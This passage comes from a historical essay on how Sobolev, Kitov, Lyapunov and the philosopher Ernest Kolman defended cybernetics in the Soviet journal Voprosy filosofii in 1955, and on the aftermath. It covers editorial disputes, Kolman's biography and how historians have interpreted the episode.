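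They argued that a nerve cell behaves like such a relay. It is either at rest or excited, and the strength of the stimulus hardly affects the form of its excitation. After firing, it briefly cannot fire again. It receives impulses from other cells through a few to several hundred junctions, called synapses, and fires if enough of them are active within a very short interval. Some synapses inhibit firing. They warned that this picture was highly simplified, but it let them compare the mechanisms of thinking and computing as well as the results. In this picture, both consisted of enormous numbers of elementary yes-or-no events.

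### Where the authors drew the line

Sobolev and his co-authors then insisted that human thought differs fundamentally and qualitatively from the work of a computer. They wrote that machines "never will replace the human brain", just as an excavator does not replace hands and a car does not replace legs. They described the computer as a tool of thought, better than a person only at narrow tasks that require working without tiring and following rules exactly.

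They gave several reasons, all based on the machines of 1955. The brain's wiring is partly random within each region, while computer designers excluded randomness from their circuits. The brain keeps working when individual cells die, but a single failed part or contact among hundreds of thousands could stop a computer. The brain also develops endlessly through its own creative work, a capacity they thought no machine would ever fully have. It is creative in how it classifies flexibly, searches its memory for images and forms new concepts.

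They were less firm about some of this than the word "never" suggests. They wrote that designers excluded randomness "at present", and that creativity was "practically" out of a machine's reach "in full measure". On the same page they promised that computers had unlimited prospects and would carry out ever more complex processes of human thinking. They had left the question more open in the proofs, where they wrote that computers could model only separate, narrow processes of thought "at the given stage of their development". At the board meeting in May, Sidorov wanted to remove these words, in case anyone inferred that later machines might replace people entirely. Kolman pointed out that the text ruled this out further on, but he thought somebody would still twist the passage. The words are not in the printed article.

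The board also objected to the explanation of the difference. In the proofs, the authors traced it "in the final analysis" to the huge difference in the number of elements. Kolman called this wrong. Rozental explained that a qualitative difference, for philosophers, meant the products of labour and of people's life in society. The authors deleted the clause, but the next sentence of the printed text still derives the richness of human thought from the "huge number of nerve cells". Kitov had told the board that he was happy to see the difference where it really lay, in man's social nature, and not where nobody had yet detected one. Yet the printed list of differences includes nothing about society. The closest item is speech, which the authors used mainly to distinguish people from animals.

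### The replies to the charges

The authors answered their opponents mostly in the last two pages, and named none of them. They complained that "our popular literature" had misinterpreted cybernetics and called it an idealist pseudoscience, though the best-known attack had appeared in the journal they were writing for. They wrote that "some of our philosophers" had made a serious mistake by rejecting the field because of the sensational publicity around it abroad, without getting to the bottom of it. At the board meeting Sidorov had asked them to replace the word "ignorance" with something milder, but they kept it in one place, where they wrote that talk of pseudoscience often covered up plain ignorance.

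They answered the charge of idealism by saying that the idea of modelling the nervous system with electronic devices was in itself "deeply materialist". They did not explain why, but anyone who expects a physical device to reproduce part of thinking is not relying on an immaterial soul. This answers the crude form of the charge, but not Bykhovsky's more careful version, in which equations take the place of material things.

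The article's only direct quotation from Wiener made the problem worse. Wiener wrote that a mechanical brain does not secrete thought as the liver does bile, that information is neither matter nor energy, and that no materialism which denies this can survive. A hostile philosopher could have taken this as a confession of idealism. The authors explained that Wiener meant only that a computer's ability to "think" comes from the information, above all the program, that a person puts into it. This is a generous reading, since the quoted lines do not mention programs or the people who write them. The authors also cut Wiener's attribution of the liver comparison to "the earlier materialists", so in the Russian it is just something people used to write.

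Peters thinks that by choosing these lines the authors implied that Wiener had dialectical materialism in mind. Flores similarly claims in his preface that the article shows where bourgeois philosophy becomes too mechanical and needs dialectical materialism to enrich it. But the authors never used the term "dialectical materialism" or cited Marx, Engels or Lenin. They claimed only that cybernetics was compatible with a materialist view of the world.

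They answered the charge of mechanicism more fully. Besides listing the differences between brain and machine, they argued that physiologists, who had so far been able only to observe the brain at work, could now experiment on models of it, and that this would develop Pavlov's own objective method. They also contradicted "Materialist", who had denied that a machine could show conditioned reflexes. A programmer, they wrote, could make a computer give a certain response to a certain signal. The response would become more reliable the more often the signal came, and the machine could "forget" it if the signal did not come for a long time. They even saw a "very primitive" counterpart to speech, which Pavlov's followers reserved for human beings, in the machine's system of commands. They were using Pavlov's vocabulary to extend the comparison between brain and machine that his followers wanted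 to forbid. The article's last sentence called for a struggle against oversimplified, mechanistic versions of that comparison.

On the replacement of workers, Sobolev and his co-authors presented Wiener as a critic of capitalism. They wrote that the Soviet press had groundlessly attributed to him the views that automation is hostile to man, that machines must replace workers, and that cybernetics should explain history. They pointed out that his forecast of a new industrial revolution was a warning about a society that values everything in money, and that his solution was a different society, which would value human life for itself. He also doubted that mathematical methods could explain the course of history, because conditions seldom stay constant for long enough.

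This account is much closer to what Wiener wrote than anything his Soviet critics had written, but it exaggerates one point. The authors claimed he predicted that people of average ability would be doomed to die out, when he had written only that they would have nothing to sell. The account is also selective. Kolman told the board that a second, more popular book by Wiener attacked the Soviet Union and its allies without naming them, and criticized the American way of life more sharply. The authors cited only the first book.

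They also contradicted themselves about Wiener. Two paragraphs after reporting his "way out", they regretted that he "does not indicate a way out" of the contradictions of capitalism and does not recognise social revolution. This may be because the board disagreed over how much to praise him, as the printed text seems to include both sides' views.

Sobolev and his co-authors acknowledged that cybernetics had military uses, writing twice that automatic machines of this kind had "great economic and military significance". A computer in a control system could calculate the likely results of several courses of action, allow for changes in outside conditions and choose the best. The uses they listed included translation, railway and air traffic, and automatic factories. They also cited two designs from the American magazine *Tele-Tech*, one for a nuclear-powered factory that could run by itself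 for a long time and one for a device to aim an aircraft's guns at a flying target. "Materialist" had used the Pentagon's interest in cybernetics as evidence against it, but they saw that interest as a reason for the Soviet Union to catch up.

They also turned the suspicion against the critics. They wrote that someone might have deliberately organised the idealist interpretation of cybernetics in the reactionary press to disorient Soviet scientists and engineers and hold back an important field. They offered no evidence, and there is no reason to believe it. But it was a clever accusation in 1955, because it implied that anyone who kept calling cybernetics a pseudoscience might be helping the capitalists.

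### Did technical language protect the authors?

Gerovitch calls the ideological language of the late Stalin years "Newspeak" and the language of cybernetics "Cyberspeak", and argues that Cyberspeak challenged Newspeak before the two merged. Newspeak relied on words such as "materialism" and "reactionary", which writers could apply to almost anything, according to a review of his book in Computing Reviews. Gerovitch also noticed that the 1955 article turned Wiener's working terms into theories, so that his "feedback mechanism" became "the theory of feedback". Peters counts the word "theory" six times in the article's definition of cybernetics. The Russian text uses it six times in the list of three parts and once more in the article's first sentence. Peters concludes that technical and abstract language served as a political defence against the philosophers.

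Kitov's remarks to the board are some evidence for this. When members objected to the word "memory", he replied that he was comparing brain and machine only in a functional sense, and defined memory as the ability to retain information. That is the kind of defence Peters describes, and the word stayed in the article. But the article was also technical partly because the editors wanted it to be. Semenov told the same meeting that it was to set out the positive content of the science, and that Kolman's article would supply the philosophical assessment.

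The closing pages do not fit Peters's reading well. The political part fills less than two of the article's twenty pages in the 1998 reprint, and the word "reactionary" occurs six times in that part and nowhere earlier. Peters recognises that the ending is ritual Newspeak, but he softens it by treating the replacement of ordinary workers with "mechanical robots" as the authors' summary of Wiener's fear. In the Russian text, this phrase is part of their attack on foreign journalists, who were supposedly carrying out the capitalists' "direct order" to persuade ordinary people that they were inferior.

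Most of the changes the philosophers asked for in May were to technical passages, on feedback in organisms, machine memory and the comparison between computers and the brain. The part Sidorov praised was the ending, with its talk of class interests and hostile ideology.

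## What did Ernest Kolman's article add, and what did the two articles change?

Ernest Kolman's "What Is Cybernetics?" followed the 1955 article in *Voprosy filosofii*, beginning on page 148, where that article ended. Kolman, a Bolshevik philosopher, was an odd ally for Sobolev and Lyapunov because he had made his career partly by denouncing mathematicians.

### The philosopher and his lecture

Kolman came from Prague, where he studied mathematics and electrical engineering before the First World War. He fought in the Austrian army, was captured by the Russians, and joined the Communist Party in 1918. In 1930 he became president of the Moscow Mathematical Society after the secret police arrested his predecessor, Dmitri Egorov. Historians also attribute to him a series of anonymous 1936 articles in *Pravda* against the mathematician Nikolai Luzin, who was accused of publishing in foreign journals,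 among other things. Peters thinks Kolman damaged the founders of the Moscow school of mathematics more than any other critic did, and adds that his victims sometimes called him the "dark angel".

After the war Kolman went back to Prague, criticised the leaders of the Czechoslovak Party in 1948, and was imprisoned in the Soviet Union. Peters says that he was in a labour camp and that he died in 1982, but both details look wrong. In the encyclopedia entry *Kolman, Arnošt*, Struik dates the imprisonment from 1948 to 1952, after which Kolman returned "fully rehabilitated" and became a professor at Moscow's Institute for the History of Science and Technology. Other biographical accounts mention no camp and say he spent three years in the Lubyanka, the secret police prison in Moscow, until Stalin's death. Stalin died in March 1953, more than three years after 1948, so Struik's dates fit better.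 Newspapers reported Kolman's death in Stockholm in January 1979. Peters probably took 1982 from Kolman's memoirs, which came out that year.

According to the usual story, Kolman lectured on cybernetics in November 1954 at the Academy of Social Sciences, which trained the Party's ideologists. The audience expected another denunciation and was shocked to hear a defence, and Kolman then went to the office of *Voprosy filosofii* to have the lecture published. This story probably comes from Kolman himself, who also gave two different accounts of how he got Wiener's book. Peters quotes from a 1954 lecture but places it at Moscow State University. Kolman may have spoken at both places.

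The link between the lecture and the article is more certain. In the passage Peters quotes, Kolman said it was easy to call cybernetics unscientific, but the enemy would hardly pay for institutes, congresses and journals merely to discredit Pavlov, since ordinary propaganda was cheaper. The printed article opens with the same argument, almost sentence for sentence. The argument is shrewd, but it shows only that Americans found cybernetics useful, which "Materialist" had never denied.

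Kolman's motives are harder to establish. He took some risk in contradicting the *Short Philosophical Dictionary* eight months after it went to press, especially as a former prisoner. But Lyapunov had already defended cybernetics to applause at an Academy institute that June, and Kolman, with his experience, may have sensed that the official line was about to change. He was still writing about cybernetics in 1964, so he probably wasn't just following the line.

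### What Kolman argued

A Czech mathematics journal soon published a free translation, Kolman (1956), *Co je to kybernetika*, which leaves out a passage on measuring information. Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov had avoided naming their opponents. Kolman named "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?" in his first sentence, along with a similar French article and a set of Polish dialogues from 1954. He wrote that all three were right to criticise the advertising around cybernetics in America, but that they overlooked everything good in it. (Pospelov says that neither of the 1955 articles argued directly with "Materialist", which is wrong about Kolman's.)

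Kolman then gave cybernetics a respectable history. The French physicist André-Marie Ampère had coined the name in a classification of the sciences, for a science that did not yet exist. The idea of a reasoning machine went back to the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull, and Pascal and Leibniz had built calculators. From Russia, Kolman included the St Petersburg engineer Odhner and A. N. Krylov, whom he credited with the first machine for integrating differential equations. He also listed four Russian and Soviet scientists, Chernyshev, Shorin, Andronov and Kulebakin, whose work had helped lead to cybernetics, but he did not explain what any of them had done.

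Peters says Kolman's history of cybernetics "borders on outlandish." Peters is wrong to claim that it includes only two people from west of Berlin, Wiener and the biologist Nicolas Rashevsky, since his own summary of it also names Pascal and Ampère. Kolman discussed Maxwell and Shannon too, and he mentioned Rashevsky only to warn against reducing biology to equations. He padded the list with Russians, but he stated plainly that an American had developed cybernetics as a new and independent field.

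Kolman called Wiener one of the best-known American mathematicians and pointed out how often Wiener's first book referred to Soviet scientists. He also wrote that Wiener was at Columbia University, though Wiener had taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology since 1919. Peters suspects that Kolman did this deliberately. Columbia had a centre for Russian studies that Senator McCarthy liked to attack, so the connection might have improved Wiener's standing with Soviet philosophers. A simple mistake is more likely, because Kolman made others. He described "Berkley", apparently the company of the American computing writer Edmund Berkeley, as an English firm.

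More usefully, Kolman wrote that the worth of cybernetics did not depend on Wiener's politics or philosophy. Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov had made convoluted arguments to present Wiener as an acceptable critic of capitalism. Kolman could go on discussing the science while conceding that Wiener was sometimes a bad philosopher, for instance when Wiener told a French magazine that whether a machine thinks is a question of definition.

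Kolman defined cybernetics as a theory of processes that differ in their nature but share a quantitative form, so that scientists can study them together. He cited as a precedent the theory of oscillations, which covers sound, heat, electricity and earthquakes. He added prices to this list because Marx had written to Engels that he hoped to work out the main laws of economic crises by analysing the rise and fall of price curves.

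Kolman explained information using the example of a 1,024-page book with an illustration on one page. Whatever the illustration shows, a reader who checks the pages one by one may need 1,024 yes-or-no answers to find it. Only ten are needed if the reader repeatedly checks half of the remaining pages, because 1,024 = 2¹⁰.

Kolman also gave a mathematical reason why machines could not replace mathematicians. Soviet logicians such as A. A. Markov and P. S. Novikov had proved that for some classes of problems no single algorithm exists, so each problem needs its own solution. This was a better argument than the 1955 article's list of differences between brains and the computers of the day, because no improvement in hardware could overturn the theorems. But it proves less than Kolman wanted, because the theorems rule out a single procedure that solves every problem in such a class but do not show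 that a human mathematician can solve them all.

### Marxist authorities against the critics

Kolman answered the main charge against cybernetics, mechanicism, by defending the use of analogy. His example was a toy mouse that wanders through a maze of 25 cells for two minutes on its first run and takes the shortest path in 15 seconds on its second. The makers told schools that it showed a conditioned reflex being formed. Kolman found this ridiculous, but he had no objection to saying that lasting electromagnetic connections had formed in the machine and bore some analogy to a reflex.

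Kolman defended analogy as a scientific method and complained that the entry on it in the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* gave only false analogies as examples. He cited Maxwell, who had treated the electromagnetic field like an incompressible fluid without believing that electricity was a fluid, and Stalin, who had compared Germany in the 1840s with Russia at the start of the twentieth century as centres of revolution. He wrote that an analogy was sound if it rested on real internal connections and if people remembered its limits. The comparison between nerve tissue and a relay met these conditions because nerve tissue obeys an "all or nothing" law and a relay is either on or off.

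Kolman then hinted that the critics who had accused cyberneticists of idealism were guilty of it themselves. Lenin had suggested that something akin to sensation might exist in the foundations of matter. Kolman warned that people who rejected every analogy between living and non-living processes were often hiding a form of vitalism, the belief that life depends on something beyond physics and chemistry.

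Kolman's best quotation came from Marx's *Grundrisse*, a set of economic manuscripts. He cited the 1939 German-language edition and translated the passage himself. In it, Marx describes machines as organs of the human brain, created by the human hand. Kolman thought this "probably" meant that people could extend the brain, within limits, as they had extended their hands. Marx's point in the passage is that machines embody human knowledge and skill, which is not quite the same as saying they can take over thinking. Still, an opponent would have had to explain to a Soviet audience why Kolman's reading of Marx was wrong.

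Sobolev and his two co-authors could not easily have supplied this protection themselves. Sobolev's rank gave them political cover, but a philosopher could still have dismissed their article as the work of technicians who had strayed outside their subject. Kolman was a philosopher with decades of practice in this sort of dispute. Pospelov, who remembers the period, says that Kolman wrote in the style the journal's readers were used to, and that this won over the people whose job was to judge the new science ideologically.

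Some historians object that Kolman used the attackers' own methods, citing authorities instead of evidence and applying philosophical labels instead of making arguments. The charge is partly fair. The quotation from Stalin is not evidence about machines, and Kolman needlessly abused the psychological testing that had "littered" Soviet psychology in the 1930s. But much of the article is ordinary explanation, with examples that a reader could check. Kolman also criticised his fellow Soviet philosophers for condemning relativity and quantum physics as reactionary because some Western writers drew idealist conclusions from them. He defended mathematical logic on the same grounds. *Voprosy filosofii* had attacked the Russian editions of two logic textbooks in 1950, and their editor, Sofya Yanovskaya, had to excuse herself in print.

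Kolman was not always consistent. He thought it absurd to say that the mouse's machine had a memory, yet two pages later he wrote that there was no better word than "memory" for the part of a computer that stores data. On that point he agreed with Lyapunov.

### Was the pairing planned?

The two articles were a deliberate pair by 26 May 1955, when Semenov spoke at the board meeting of one article for the science and one for the philosophy.

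No source establishes who thought of pairing the two articles, or when. If Kolman really took his lecture to the journal in November 1954, it probably arrived some months before the other manuscript. The editors may simply have had two articles on one subject and seen that they fitted together well. They may also have wanted a philosopher's support as political protection before printing anything, or the Central Committee may have asked for it, but nobody has produced evidence for either.

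### After the summer of 1955

Both articles soon appeared abroad. The East Berlin periodical *Forum* published Kolman's under its German title before the end of 1955. The Czech journal printed the article by Sobolev and colleagues in its first issue for 1956 and Kolman's in its second, where the translator referred readers to the first issue for the mathematics of information.

In the Soviet Union, the 1955 reprint of the fourth edition of the *Short Philosophical Dictionary* dropped the entry on cybernetics. Pospelov treats this as a sign that readers took whatever *Voprosy filosofii* printed as the official view. Rozental was involved in both the dictionary and the journal, so the decisions to drop the entry and to publish the articles may well have had a common origin.

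The best-known convert to cybernetics is Viktor Glushkov, later a leading figure in the field in the Soviet Union. He was a mathematician in Sverdlovsk when, according to a popular biography, he read the 1955 article together with Kitov's book on digital computers and realized that a computer was more than a large adding machine. He later led work on the "Kiev" computer. The article may have shaped his ideas, but it did not create his opportunity to work on computers, since Lebedev's group in Kiev had had a working one since 1951.

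In 1958 Lyapunov brought out the first volume of *Problemy kibernetiki*, which eventually ran to 41 volumes, and Poletaev published *Signal*, the first Soviet monograph on cybernetics. Wiener's *Cybernetics* also appeared in Russian, edited by Povarov, who had borrowed it from a Moscow library a few years before. The publisher removed every passage that a reader might take as criticism of the Soviet system. Krushanov dates the translation to 1959, but Pospelov and Fet give 1958 and timed their book to its fortieth anniversary, so 1958 is the safer date. Cybernetics had won acceptance, but there was still no agreed definition of it. Another article that Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov published that year gave four different definitions, according to Peters.

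Aksel Berg, an admiral and radio engineer, did the most to bring about the Academy of Sciences' council on cybernetics. As deputy minister of defence from 1953 to 1957, he wrote secret reports blaming the suppression of cybernetics for the Soviet lag in information science. In April 1959 he sent the Academy's leadership a proposal that Lyapunov had edited. The Academy set up the council later that year, with Berg as chairman and Lyapunov as his deputy.

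The Soviet Union did not need the two articles to build computers. The armed forces wanted the machines, and Soviet engineers built several while the attacks on cybernetics were at their height. The "Strela" was in serial production from 1953. Pospelov believes that without the military's support, conservative philosophers would have held the field back for decades, as happened with genetics. The comparison is weak because Lysenko controlled posts and institutes in biology and had a rival theory to protect. The critics of cybernetics had neither, and their articles had not stopped anyone from building a computer.

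The political thaw would probably have made the word "cybernetics" acceptable even without the two articles. Krushanov attributes much of the change to the relaxation after the Party congress of February 1956, at which Khrushchev denounced Stalin. The congress took place half a year after the articles appeared, so it cannot explain them. But Khrushchev also used it to call for the automation of whole factories, and it is hard to imagine the ban on Wiener lasting long afterwards. Berg was pressing in the same direction from inside the government.

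The articles probably advanced Soviet cybernetics by a year or two. They also let people outside the secret institutes discuss it in public, which Berg's reports could not do. This mattered most to scholars who had no military customer. Gerovitch describes Soviet cybernetics as a social movement for radical reform in science and society, and the council's later sections support at least the scientific part of that description. Peters notes that by 1967 the sections were sheltering structural linguistics and non-Pavlovian physiology.
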